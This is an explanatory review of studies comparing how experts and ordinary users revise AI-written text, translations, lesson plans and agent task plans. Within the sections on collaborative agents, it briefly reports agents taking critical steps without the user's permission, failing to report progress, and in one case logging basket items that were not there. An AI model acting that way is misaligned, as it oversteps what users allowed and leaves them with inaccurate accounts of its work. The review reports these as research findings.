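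The editors named some faults that LAMP's list leaves out, such as invented facts and lists with inconsistent numbering. They also complained that answers over-explained. The machine texts were indeed the longest, averaging 216 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 184 for the edited versions and 153 for human-written answers to the same requests. For open questions, the averages were 186, 128 and 89. Even after editing, the texts were still much longer than answers people wrote from scratch. This looks like anchoring, where the length of the machine draft influences the editor, but it could also reflect different instructions, since the human answers came from an older dataset.

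*Beemo* can't show how often its expert editors improved a text or made it worse. Artemova and colleagues built it to test software that detects machine writing. Expert editing did help texts evade detection, but nobody scored their quality before and after. Editors could also skip answers that needed no changes or were too bad to save, and the researchers discarded these. The collection therefore leaves out good answers that an editor might have spoiled and the worst ones, which an editor might have failed to repair.

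### Editors and ChatGPT on the same letters

Another way to measure what an expert adds is to give a person and a model the same text to revise. Janssen, Raven and colleagues (2026), in *Can ChatGPT Do the Same?*, did this with four Dutch business letters and e-mails. Organisations had written them, so this is not post-editing of machine output, but it does isolate the skill of revising. Three editors from one agency, each with more than 20 years' experience, received only the instruction to make each text a good letter or e-mail. ChatGPT, in the version available in late 2023 and early 2024, revised the same texts under three different prompts:

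- a simple request to make the text reader-friendly
- a request to rewrite it at level B1, the intermediate level of a European scale of language proficiency
- an eight-step procedure modelled on how the editors worked

The editors made the letters much easier to read, as measured by a Dutch readability program. The B1 prompt came closest to matching them, and only its revisions and the editors' were free of errors by the researchers' count. The simple prompt did worse on clarity and introduced mistakes. The researchers were surprised that the eight-step procedure, which described an expert's method to the model, also did worse than the B1 prompt.

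One letter, from an occupational health firm, told an employer how to claim benefits for a pregnant employee. With the simple prompt, ChatGPT opened by congratulating the employer on the expansion of the team. Janssen and colleagues suggest it did so because pregnancy and congratulations often occur together in text. The sentence is fluent and cheerful but wrong, because the team is about to lose a member for at least 16 weeks.

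The editor called Ann in the study put the main message first and organized the letter under questions an employer might ask. She also explained that the leave becomes longer if the baby arrives late. Her colleague Hank said that in practice he would first ask the client whether to send the letter at all. That question can matter more than any change of wording, but it is unlikely to appear in the output of a model told to improve a letter.

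Expert revision can also remove or change content, which is easy to miss when the result reads well. The original letter advised the employer to agree with the employee on when she would return and for how many hours, but Ann's version omits this advice. The original also said that the type of benefit "will be determined" by when the employee fell ill, without saying who decides. Ann wrote that "we determine" it, which makes the sender responsible. The researchers did not count either change as an error, and Ann may have had reasons for both. But a client who needed the advice in the letter might think that omitting it made the letter worse. With three editors and four letters, the study is too small to show how often this happens.

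### Literary translation

Translation researchers have long compared three versions of the same text: raw machine output, the post-edited version and a professional's translation made without a machine. The third version is the human-only baseline that LAMP's ranking lacks. In *Creativity in translation* (2022), Guerberof-Arenas and Toral compared all three for a Kurt Vonnegut short story translated from English into Catalan and Dutch. They used a neural translation system trained on literature, an older technology than today's chatbots. Every reviewer found the human translation the most creative, the post-edited version second and the raw output last. Experts often thought the post-edited version was unfit for publication.

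Translation researchers measure creativity by counting creative shifts. They mark the places in a text where a literal rendering would fall flat, such as a pun or an invented word, and count a shift wherever the translator departed from the literal. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) traces this measure to work by Bayer-Hohenwarter in 2011.

Post-editing fell short of translating afresh partly because the machine tended to produce literal solutions. A translator who starts with the source has to find some way of handling each pun, and may find a good one, but a post-editor already has a sentence that is grammatical and roughly right, and so has less reason to look for something better. Guerberof-Arenas and Toral concluded that the machine draft constrains the translator. *Post-editese* (2019) is named after the resulting style of post-edited text, which exaggerates the traits that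 mark ordinary translations.

Readers may lose less than the experts' judgments suggest. In an earlier study, *The impact of post-editing and machine translation on creativity and reading experience* (2020), the same two researchers had 88 Catalan readers each read a raw machine, post-edited or human translation of a story. Readers found the raw machine version worse than the other two. Their ratings of the post-edited and human versions did not differ significantly, even though the human version again scored higher for creativity. Unlike an expert reviewer, a reader who has only the translation does not know when a pun has been lost.

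Post-editors may also have less incentive to rethink a sentence. A Dutch translator quoted by Janssen and colleagues says editing machine text pays about half as much as translating but takes just as much labour. The lower pay could make the gap larger in professional translation than in an experiment.

No one appears to have repeated the full three-way comparison with a current language model, but several studies cover parts of it. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* summarises a 2025 study in which researchers tried several prompts for creative translation with ChatGPT. A simple instruction to translate creatively worked best, but no prompt brought the output close to human translation in most of the languages.

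In the most careful test of raw output, from June 2026, Ferstler and colleagues compared published English translations of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels with machine versions, using the first 8,000 or so words of each. GPT-5.4 translated each opening in pieces, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the drafts and sent weak ones back for revision, so the machine version had already had a kind of automatic post-editing. Fifteen keen readers each read two of the openings in both versions, without being told which was which.

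After reading whole excerpts, readers preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 cases, too few to rule out chance. When they compared short passages side by side, they preferred it in 522 of 772 cases, a significant difference. They also rated the human translations higher as publishable work. They correctly identified the machine version in only 17 of 30 cases, close to guessing, and tended to prefer whichever version they believed was human. The machine translations scored higher on all the automatic measures of quality, including ratings by models used as judges.

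These results change what a post-editor would have to do. The older system translated literally throughout, while the 2026 pipeline won about a third of the side-by-side comparisons, and its quality varied much more within a single book than the human translator's did. An editor could keep the good passages and retranslate the weak ones. It is unknown whether the result would match a fully human translation, because Ferstler and colleagues did not include a post-edited version.

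In *The impact of postediting on AI generative translation in Yemeni context* (2026), translators post-edited ChatGPT's translation of *They Die Strangers*, a work of fiction by Mohammad Abdulwali. Some kept the machine's text almost unchanged, while others discarded it and wrote their own. The second group was no longer post-editing, so their translations reflect the translator more than the draft. Averaging the two groups' results could show a moderate benefit that neither group experienced.

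### Lesson plans, recipes and diets

Studies of prose and translation show how experts revise wording, but a plan also has to work in practice. *ChatGPT in Lesson Preparation* (2024) reports the best trial of professionals using a model to prepare plans. It was published by the Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that tests teaching methods. The trial involved 259 science teachers at 68 secondary schools in England. One group used ChatGPT, with a guide to using it well, to prepare lessons for pupils aged 11 to 13, and the other group prepared theirs without generative AI.

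Teachers who used ChatGPT spent an average of 56.2 minutes a week on preparation, 31 per cent less than the 81.5 minutes spent by teachers who worked without it. A panel of teachers who did not know which group had produced which materials found no difference in quality. The drafts were therefore worth having, but the panel did not score ChatGPT's unrevised output, so we can't tell from the trial how much the teachers' revisions contributed. The panel also judged the materials on paper and did not watch the lessons, so the problem Wardle found with crochet patterns could still apply.

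Interviews suggest that teachers do a lot of work to make AI output usable. The 57 teachers in Sweden and Australia interviewed for *When the prompting stops* (Selwyn, Ljungqvist and Sonesson, 2025) described reviewing and repairing what generative AI tools produced, and sometimes reworking it completely. They drew on their understanding of teaching and on what they knew about their own classes. A workable plan depends partly on local knowledge, such as a host's knowledge that his oven is small, which a model lacks unless somebody supplies it.

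The interviews are consistent with the trial. Teachers can spend a lot of effort repairing a draft and still finish sooner than if they had started from scratch, and they can stop using a tool for tasks where it creates more work than it saves. Interviews are a poor guide to how often drafts need repairs, because people remember annoying repairs better than smooth ones. But the interviews do show what the repairs consist of, which the trial's averages do not.

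Nobody seems to have run a controlled comparison in which chefs correct AI-written recipes, or dietitians correct AI-written diets, and the plans are scored before and after. In the nearest studies, experts judged the output but did not revise it. Three dietitians marked the 48 diets for phenylketonuria described earlier, and Souza at America's Test Kitchen judged the chatbot's cookie recipe.

These experts might not fix the errors in what they read. In the phenylketonuria test, only recalculating the nutrients revealed that most of the diets contained too little phenylalanine. For errors of this kind, how an expert checks the diet may matter as much as what the expert knows. A dietitian who revises it by eye might improve the choice of foods but leave the shortfall in place, while one who puts the menu through a nutrient database would probably find it.

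A chef, by contrast, can cook the dish and taste it, though tasting would not reveal an allergen. The experiment would be inexpensive to run with recipes. A few chefs could revise a few dozen recipes, and a blind panel could taste both versions.

### Expert feedback on an agent's work

An expert can also improve a plan without rewriting it, by telling the model what is wrong and letting it try again. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *UpBench* on 322 real jobs from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work. The jobs were simple and fixed-price, in fields such as writing, translation, engineering and data entry. For each job, an experienced freelancer wrote a checklist of 5 to 20 requirements. An agent did the work, and a freelancer marked it against the checklist and commented on each item. If the agent failed, it could use the comments to make a second attempt.

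A job counted as complete only if it met every requirement the checklist labelled critical or important. The rescue rate in the table is the share of failed jobs that passed after the agent received feedback and tried again.

| Model | Passed at first | Passed after feedback | Rescue rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

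The rescue rate is close to a repair rate, except that the model made the repairs. Expert comments helped the model complete about one in five of the jobs it had failed. It failed the rest again, even though a specialist had listed the faults. As with LAMP's marked phrases, pointing out the faults was often not enough for the model to fix them. A freelancer with the same list might have finished more of the jobs by hand, but Yi and colleagues did not test that.

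Even one in five may overstate the value of the feedback, because the agents had no second attempt without comments. Some of the rescued jobs might have passed on a retry alone. Repeated attempts greatly raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's success rate on *TravelPlanner*, but there a program could check hundreds of attempts for one that passed. A single retry would help much less, though probably a little. Yi and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also did not measure whether two freelancers would have given the same work the same marks.

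The comments addressed the same checklist that decided whether the second attempt passed. An agent could therefore pass by fixing the listed items, even if the rest of the work got worse. The checklists mostly covered requirements that someone could verify within a minute or two, such as a word count or the number of recommendations in a report, and left out taste and polish. Only failed jobs went back for revision, so the test could not have shown whether feedback made sound work worse.

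The researchers all worked for Upwork, which earns money when clients hire freelancers, so it has an interest in showing that agents need human experts. Its freelancers also wrote the checklists, gave the feedback and marked the results. The researchers acknowledge most of these weaknesses, which are no reason to dismiss the figures. The agents were also basic by 2026 standards, with no web access and only simple tools for reading attachments and saving files. A better-equipped agent might pass more of the jobs at the first attempt, leaving the expert with fewer but perhaps harder failures to fix.

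## What changes when an ordinary user revises the plan?

The Upwork freelancers who commented on the agents' work were specialists in it, but someone who asks an agent to set an alarm or plan a holiday usually isn't a specialist. Such a user can only read the plan and change whatever looks wrong. Two experiments tested how much these users help, with conflicting results. In one, users who edited an agent's plans spoiled some good ones and fixed few flawed ones. In the other, most people who worked alongside an agent preferred the outcome to what an agent had produced alone. The most likely reason for the difference is that the second group knew things about the task that the agent did not.

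### Six errands with an editable plan

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, gave six everyday tasks to 248 people from Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. Each person worked with an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model that was already dated by then. The agent first wrote a numbered plan in plain English, then turned each main step into one action, such as a call to a flight-booking tool. All the actions were simulated, including payments and alarms.

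About half the participants could edit the plan before the agent carried it out, by rewriting, adding, deleting or splitting steps. About half could supervise the execution by approving each action, asking for a different one or entering their own. This made four groups of 60 to 64 people. One could only edit, one could only supervise, one could do both, and one could do neither, so the agent worked unaided in that group.

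Everyone started from the same six plans. The plans for an alarm, a return flight between London and Amsterdam, and a week in Japan were sound. Those for two currency transactions, a credit card payment and a television repair were flawed. The researchers graded every edited plan on this scale:

- 1: leaves out part of the request
- 2: covers the request but breaks the format rules
- 3: would lead the agent to at least one wrong action
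- 4: has missing or wrong details
- 5: complete

They also checked each task's final result against a fixed answer. In the table, the ranges for edited plans cover the two groups that could edit, and the last four columns give the percentage of correct results in each group.

| Task | Original plan | Edited plan | Neither | Supervised only | Edited only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency (flawed) | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
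| Credit card (flawed) | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78 | 72 | 66 | 75 |
| TV repair (flawed) | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44 | 42 | 36 | 52 |
| Alarm (sound) | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
| Flight (sound) | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98 | 91 | 92 | 90 |
| Japan trip (sound) | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6 | 23 | 3 | 22 |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54 | 53 | 47 | 56 |

Editing lowered the average quality of the plans from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7, a small but statistically significant drop. All three sound plans and the already flawed television repair plan got worse. The credit card plan hardly changed, and only the currency plan improved. Across all six tasks, the four groups' success rates did not differ significantly.

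A plan that starts at 5 cannot rise, so some drop was likely once users edited the sound plans. The averages put only loose limits on the share of plans that users spoiled. A spoiled plan loses between one and four points, so an average of 4.3 could mean that users slightly damaged 70 per cent of the alarm plans or badly damaged about 18 per cent.

Of the 121 participants who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. They used the delete button 394 times and the buttons for adding and splitting steps a combined 309 times. One participant who found the planning stage hard wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)", which was a good approach for half of the tasks.

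The study cannot separate the effect of a bad plan from that of a risky task, because the three tasks with flawed plans were also the three that people in a pilot test considered riskiest. Another weakness is that He and colleagues graded the edited plans themselves. They also excluded four people who had produced more than three low-quality plans each, which probably makes the editors look slightly better than they were.

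### The alarm and the currency exchange

In the alarm task, the user wants an alarm at 7:30 every weekday morning, and then wants to cancel Thursday's and change it to 8:00 in the evening. The agent's plan has three main steps:

1. Set an alarm for 7:30 a.m., Monday to Friday.
2. Cancel the 7:30 a.m. alarm on Thursday.
3. Set an alarm for 8:00 p.m. on Thursday.

Each step becomes one action, and the agent usually carried out all three correctly. Across the combined groups, about 92 per cent of the participants who could not edit the plan got the right alarms, compared with about 78 per cent of those who could. This was the only task in which editing significantly lowered the success rate.

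The averages don't show which edits caused the harm, but a careful reader could go wrong in several places. The original heading of step 1 includes "every day", although the line below it specifies Monday to Friday, so a user might try to fix an error that isn't there. Step 2 undoes part of step 1, so it looks wasteful, but deleting it would leave two alarms on Thursday. Few people move a morning alarm to the evening, so a user might also think 8:00 p.m. is a mistake and change it to 8:00 a.m.

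In the currency task, by contrast, the plan looks fine but is broken. The user wants to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. Step 1 of the plan is to log in to the account, and step 2 is to conduct the foreign exchange transactions, with the purchase listed as 2.1 and the sale as 2.2. The software produces only one action for each main step, so the agent logged in, bought the euros and finished without making the sale, although a person reading the plan would expect both transactions to happen.

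To fix the plan, a user had to split step 2 so that the sale became its own step, but the wording about the transactions could stay the same. None of the 127 participants who could not edit the plan got the right result. Those who supervised the execution might notice the missing sale, but by then they could no longer add a step. Among participants who could edit, 10 per cent of one group and 13 per cent of the other got both transactions.

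The repair rate was roughly one in ten, even though a tutorial had explained the rule about steps and actions. Most participants said they trusted the plan, probably because it looked orderly and mentioned everything they had asked for. Catching the error required knowing how this particular agent processed its plans, so a professional currency trader might have missed it too.

The other flawed plans were no easier to fix. The television plan ended with a step to notify the user, which matched none of the agent's tools, so the right edit was to delete it. In the researchers' example run, the agent requested the repair twice. Users readily deleted steps, but the average grade of this plan still fell.

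The credit card plan lacked a step for finding the full card number, since the user had given only the last five digits. The researchers explain in their appendix that the agent cannot complete the whole task correctly without that number, yet they recorded a correct outcome 78 per cent of the time when nobody intervened. Grades for written plans are therefore an imperfect guide to what the agent achieved, so the success rates matter more.

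### Supervising the trip to Japan

The plan for the trip to Japan was correct, but the agent almost always failed to carry it out. The user wants to visit seven places, one on a fixed date, and stay in hotels costing no more than 10,000 yen a night. The agent first gets several itineraries from a planning tool. It is then supposed to show them to the user and ask for a choice before booking the hotels.

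When the agent ran without supervision, it tended to pick the first route, which conflicted with the request, instead of the second, which was correct. The mistake then carried over into the hotel bookings. Only 6 per cent of the unsupervised trips were right when users left the plan unchanged, and 3 per cent when they edited it.

Editing the plan helped little here, because the itineraries did not exist until the agent had run the planning tool. A supervisor could then compare the route the agent had picked with the request and replace it with the other one. Supervision significantly improved the results, but still only 23 per cent of trips were right with untouched plans and 22 per cent with edited ones.

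This was the only task in which supervision significantly raised the success rate. On the alarm and the flight, people who only supervised did slightly worse than those who let the agent work alone, though the difference may be due to chance. Even so, He and colleagues consider supervising the execution more reliably useful than editing the plan, and the errors they found support this view. Of the 717 tasks in which the plan had the top grade, 235 ended with a wrong result. Nearly always, the agent had filled in a detail wrongly or failed to produce a valid action, errors that nobody could have seen in the plan.

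Editing made the work more mentally demanding and frustrating. People who edited or supervised a stage felt less confident about it than those who left it to the agent. The agent was often wrong, so lower confidence is not necessarily bad.

### An agent that consults the user

A second experiment turned out much better for the user. In *Collaborative Gym*, Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) built a workspace where a person and an agent can edit the same document and message each other at any time. Ninety-nine people used it for 150 sessions, 50 each on planning a trip, analysing tables of data, and writing a related-work section (the part of a research paper that surveys earlier studies). The agent ran on an August 2024 version of GPT-4o and decided at each point whether to do some work, send a message or wait.

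In one session, a user and an agent co-created a plan for a week in London, rather than the user correcting a finished draft. The user wanted business class with a lie-flat bed, and the agent drafted an itinerary and asked for comments. The user explained that the seven days had to include travel, then asked when to visit the British Museum, whether the Tower of London was the best landmark and which flights were direct. The agent answered and added flight options and choices for the sixth day to the plan.

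After each session, participants compared the joint result with one that an autonomous agent had produced from the opening request alone. They preferred the joint result in 86 per cent of the travel sessions, 74 per cent of the data analyses and 66 per cent of the related-work sections. With 50 sessions per task, each figure has a margin of error of about 10 to 13 percentage points, so all three are clearly above 50 per cent.

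These figures probably overstate how much better the joint results were. Participants judged work they had helped produce, and they could easily tell which version was theirs. Not all were lay users, because Shao and colleagues hired some travel planners through Upwork and looked for people with relevant experience for the other tasks. The study also has no human-only baseline, so a participant might have planned an equally good trip without the agent.

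The users' preference is more striking because the agents collaborated poorly. The researchers reviewed all 150 sessions and found communication failures in 65 per cent of them. In 40 per cent, the agent lost track of the state of the task or the conversation. In a third, it failed to report progress or say when it had finished. In 29 per cent it did not explain or confirm what it was about to do, and in 18 per cent it took a critical step without permission. Users still saw every task through to the end.

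Simulated users were less persistent. In a separate test, GPT-4o played the user, and the agent had at most 30 actions to finish. The travel requests came from *TravelPlanner*, but the researchers gave constraints such as the budget only to the simulated user. A program scored the finished plans from 0 to 1. The table compares autonomous agents with the version that consults the user. Its last two columns show the completion rate multiplied by the score, so an unfinished plan counts as zero.

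| Model | Finished, alone | Finished, consulting | Score, alone | Score, consulting | With zeros, alone | With zeros, consulting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3% | 73.5% | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98.0% | 85.3% | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 94.1% | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.5% | 70.6% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

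Every model produced better plans when it consulted the user but finished fewer of them. When unfinished plans count as zero, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly gains from consulting the user, and GPT-4o does slightly worse than it did alone. Scoring unfinished plans as zero is harsh, since a real traveller would keep going, as the real participants did. But comparing only finished plans is too generous, because the consulting agents may have failed to finish plans for the hardest trips.

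Letting an agent message the user did not by itself improve its score. In the data analyses, a simpler GPT-4o agent that could send messages but had no separate step for deciding when to send them scored 0.31, compared with 0.41 for the autonomous agent and 0.43 for the messaging agent that had this step.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The scoring may explain the difference. He and colleagues compared each result with a fixed answer, while the real users of *Collaborative Gym* said which version they liked better. People may well favour something they helped to make, which would tend to raise their opinion of the versions they worked on. However, a program with fixed rules scored the simulated trips, and the finished plans still improved with all four models, so users' liking for their own work can't explain the whole difference.

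The format of the plan may also have caused some of these problems. A user who wants both currency transactions has to know the rule about main steps, whereas a user in *Collaborative Gym* can type what they want and let the agent update the document. The format explains most of the trouble with the currency plan. It probably also contributed to the damage to plans that were already sound, since a small change to one numbered step can affect what the agent does with the rest.

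Clumsy tools may not be the main problem. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 13 staff at a US research lab to revise plans for answering questions such as what the average tuition fee is at the top universities. The plans were drawn as diagrams of linked subtasks, and some contained errors. In one session, participants could edit single steps or type comments on the whole plan. In the other, they could also comment on a selected part and have the system merge or split steps. The extra tools saved some effort, but participants produced slightly better plans without them.

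The same researchers also tested how well a language model revises a faulty plan for an arithmetic problem when given a written instruction. When the model rewrote the whole plan, the new plan led to the right answer 84 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent when it made a series of separate edits. The gap was especially wide when the plan needed an additional step (86 against 27 per cent), because a mistake in an early edit could disrupt the later ones. A model made these edits, so the result does not transfer directly to people, but it does show that changing linked steps one at a time is risky.

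The third candidate, information that only the user holds, fits the evidence best. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, the request already contained every time, amount and date that the agent needed from the user. The participants were working on someone else's tasks, for a bonus of five pence per good plan or correct result, and had no wishes of their own to add. Even a perfect editor could only fix the errors in three plans and leave the other three alone. In *Collaborative Gym*, many of the participants had a real trip to plan or a real paper to write, and their opening request included only part of what they wanted.

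The simulated trips are the clearest case because the researchers deliberately hid the constraints. An autonomous agent that doesn't know the budget can meet it only by luck, while an agent that asks the user can find out what it is. This makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the autonomous agent. A fuller request at the start might have produced some of the benefit without any further involvement from the user, but neither experiment tested that.

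People can't always write the full request in advance, though. Researchers interviewed seven frequent travel planners aged 23 to 31 for *AlterAtlas* (2026), a travel-planning system. One said that for such a tool to succeed, "you need constant user input". The interviewees imagined how constraints would affect the trip as it went on, and those who planned for groups had to reconcile travellers who wanted different things. Several also came to trust an itinerary by researching the places themselves. These seven may not be typical, but families who disagree about a holiday would probably have the same problem.

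Users' private information is also only part of the explanation. The people writing related-work sections had expert knowledge and firm views on how to organise the papers, but they preferred the joint result least often and rated the collaboration at only 3.06 out of 5. They often had to direct the agent step by step. A user's knowledge helps only if the agent asks for it or the user volunteers it, and the agent acts on it.

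### Correcting a plan and supplying preferences

A user who changes a plan may be correcting it or expressing a preference. A correction brings the plan closer to the original request, as when someone splits the currency step. A preference adds to the request or changes it, as when the traveller to London asks for a bed that lies flat. *Magentic-UI* (2025), which describes an agent that shows users its plan before it acts, gives reasons for editable plans that cover both kinds of edit. Users may know how they expect the task to be done, and in some fields they may plan better than the agent.

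*A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning* (2025) reports an experiment that included both kinds of edit. Users could correct, in plain language, a plan that a household robot had based on visual input. In one demonstration, a user first corrected the plan for handling a jug and then asked for less water. The plan had no errors before the second request, but this user wanted something different. In a cleaning task, every participant arrived at a plan that the robot could carry out, after an average of 2.4 rounds. The model only partly satisfied four of 24 requests, because it left out some of the changes or added others that nobody had asked for.

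The distinction affects how researchers should count edits, because a study that scores every edit against a fixed answer will count some preferences as errors. Suppose a participant in *Plan-Then-Execute* had moved Thursday's alarm to 8:00 a.m. Under that scoring, the edit would make a correct plan wrong. If the user were setting their own alarm at home, the same edit might be exactly right.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had twelve employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI for three errands. Users could edit the plan, take over the browser or send messages along the way. Seven added their own preferences at the planning stage, and some users revised their goals later, for example by ordering more food once they had seen the menu. Whenever a user changed the goal, the researchers changed the correct answer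 to match.

The results were often wrong even by this flexible standard. The counts leave out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

| Errand | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant in the basket | 1 of 9 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe website | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

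The only failure with the pizza followed from one participant's preference for adding garlic puffs and fries to the order. The agent's log listed three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two. With the aquarium passes, the agent usually failed to find the child's ticket price and estimated one. Three of the six people this happened to noticed, but none of them found the right answer. Only two of the twelve people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affected the price.

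These users readily told the agent what they wanted, but often didn't notice when they hadn't got it. They also disagreed about what counted as an error. One person saw that the agent had found five of six tuna recipes and decided that five was "probably good enough". That is reasonable when choosing a starter, but a missing recipe could be dangerous if the list were of dishes to keep away from a guest with a fish allergy.

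### Newer agents

The evidence is less clear on whether ordinary users still spoil sound plans when the agent is stronger. The 2026 studies of the pizza orders and the diagrams don't settle the question. Their participants worked in technology and used AI often, so they were probably better at revising plans than most people. Neither experiment compared edited plans with the same plans left untouched, so they can't show how often editing spoils a plan. The agents were not necessarily new, either. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used GPT-4o in a later test with Magentic-UI, and the errands may well have run on a model of similar age.

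*The Default Trap* (2026) tested written plans on newer agents, with no human editors involved. It gave agents one of two plans, or none, for retail and airline tasks. The plans set priorities for what to look up first and strongly affected that choice, but the success rate changed by between −6.7 and +5.1 percentage points, and none of the changes was clearly different from zero. In the retail tasks, for example, a model called Luna succeeded 80.0 per cent of the time without a plan and 77.8 or 75.6 per cent with one. In a different set of tasks, a Gemini model succeeded every time without a plan, but 86.1 or 80.6 per cent of the time with one.

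The GPT-3.5 agent in *Plan-Then-Execute* had to turn each main step into one action, so a missing step meant a missing transaction. An agent that can depart from its plan may recover from a bad edit, but it may also ignore a good one. If this is generally true, ordinary users' repair and spoil rates could both fall as agents improve.

Preferences are different, because an agent can't tell from a flawless plan that the traveller hates early flights. Unstated needs were also GPT-5.6's weak point in *TREK*. Ordinary users may soon find few errors to correct in an itinerary, but they may still be the only ones who know that the trip has to fit around a grandmother's afternoon nap.

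## How do experts and lay people compare on the same output?

The writers who edited LAMP's paragraphs and the Prolific users who edited an agent's plans started from different drafts, so we can't tell from their results how much the editor's skill matters. A fair comparison gives experts and lay people the same output, or at least the same model and task. Researchers have made such comparisons with advertisements, articles, translations and course designs.

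### Advertisements and articles

Chen and Chan (2024), in *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, had experts and non-experts write advertising copy, either alone or with a language model. The model acted either as a ghostwriter, which produced most of the text, or as a sounding board, which commented on text the person had written. Chen and Chan measured the quality of the ads by the clicks they attracted on major social media platforms.

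The sounding board improved the non-experts' advertisements. The ghostwriter's drafts gave the non-experts no significant benefit and made the experts' advertisements worse. The science teachers in England, by contrast, saved time with ChatGPT without losing quality.

*Large Language Model in Creative Work* attributes the harm to anchoring, based on a text analysis showing that people with a ghostwriter stayed too close to what it had written. This probably hurt experts more because they would have written better copy on their own. With a sounding board, non-experts wrote copy that was closer in meaning to the experts' copy. The similarity alone would be weak evidence of improvement, since experts can be wrong about what attracts customers, but the clicks improved too.

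Clicks come from an advertisement's intended audience, who don't know they are judging anything. But an exaggerated promise can attract clicks, and those clicks may not lead to sales. The experiment also dates from the first two years after ChatGPT's launch. A better AI ghostwriter might harm experts less, or it might anchor them more firmly because its drafts look more finished.

Some non-experts know more about a task than others. In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) compared three groups of employees at IG Group, a UK-based online trading firm. Twelve were web analysts who write investing articles for the firm's website. Another 26 were marketing specialists, who had never written such an article but knew roughly what the analysts did. The other 40 were technology specialists, such as software developers and data scientists. Everyone had to outline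 and then write an article, and the researchers randomly chose who could use a purpose-built AI tool. IG executives graded the results from 1 to 5, according to Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts*.

| Group | Outline without AI | Outline with AI | Article with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
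| Technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | About 3.4 |

With the tool, all three groups produced outlines of about the same quality, better than those the analysts had made without it. The marketers' articles came very close to the analysts', but the technologists' did not. Two sources report different scores for the technologists, though in both the tool did little to improve their writing. Harvard Business Review gives 3.38 with the tool and 3.42 without it, while *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) gives 3.42 as the score with the tool.

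Rand reports that the tool saved time across the groups, cutting the average time for outlining from 63 minutes to 23 and for writing from 87 minutes to 22. A developer who had to write an article could probably have used it to produce one of the same mediocre quality much faster.

After interviewing the participants, the researchers concluded that the technologists didn't know enough about this kind of writing to decide which of the tool's suggestions to keep. The marketers knew the language the analysts used and could refine the text. One participant compared outlining an article to imagining a marathon and writing it to running one. But the researchers could not assign people to occupations at random, and the technologists may have scored lower because they write less in their jobs or care less about a marketing article.

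With only 12 analysts, some using the tool and some not, the gap between 4.12 and 4.18 is too small to be meaningful. The study gives stronger evidence that the technologists fell behind than that the marketers caught up. Vendraminelli told Harvard Business Review that "Expertise is irreplicable", which is hard to reconcile with the marketers' scores being so close to the experts'. Fortune (2026) describes the marketers' articles as comparable in quality to the analysts'.

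None of the reported scores is for an unedited article, so they don't show whether editing improved the tool's draft. The technologists made the draft worse if it would have earned 3.9 unedited, and improved it considerably if it would have earned 2.9. The researchers designed the tool with IG in about 2024, so a newer model's raw draft might score higher than either figure.

The results suggest that "layperson" is too broad a label for people who revise household plans. Someone who cooks every evening may differ from a chef in roughly the way the marketers differed from the analysts, and may get much more from a drafted recipe than someone who never cooks.

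### Correcting a translation without the source language

A task can also require several skills, and strength in one may make up for weakness in another. A translator, for example, has to know both languages and understand the subject. Before chatbots, several researchers had people who couldn't read the original correct machine translations. The statistical systems of the time produced much rougher text than current models, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest, but the kinds of error people could and couldn't repair are still informative.

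In *Enabling Monolingual Translators*, Koehn (2010) gave ten Edinburgh students English machine translations of eight news stories, four from Arabic and four from Chinese. None of the students knew either language. For half the stories they had only the machine's text, and for the other half they could also see alternative phrases and suggested endings for their sentences. A sentence counted as correct only if it was fluent and had the same meaning as a professional reference translation.

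On average, the students translated 35 per cent of the Arabic sentences and 28 per cent of the Chinese sentences correctly. Professional translators scored only 61 and 66 per cent, so the standard was harsh. The judges rejected a professional's translation of one headline, "Heavy Rains Plague Western India Leaving 43 Dead", though it seems accurate.

Scores varied widely around the averages, both by person and by story. The best student got half of the sentences right in both languages, about as many as the weakest professional did in Arabic. On an Arabic story about Iraqi forces, students who edited the plain machine text scored 45 per cent and the professionals 50. On a Chinese sports story, the figures were 12 and 64 per cent. Koehn takes this variation as a hint that knowledge of the subject matters. He did not test what the students knew, though, and the machine's drafts were better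 for some stories than for others.

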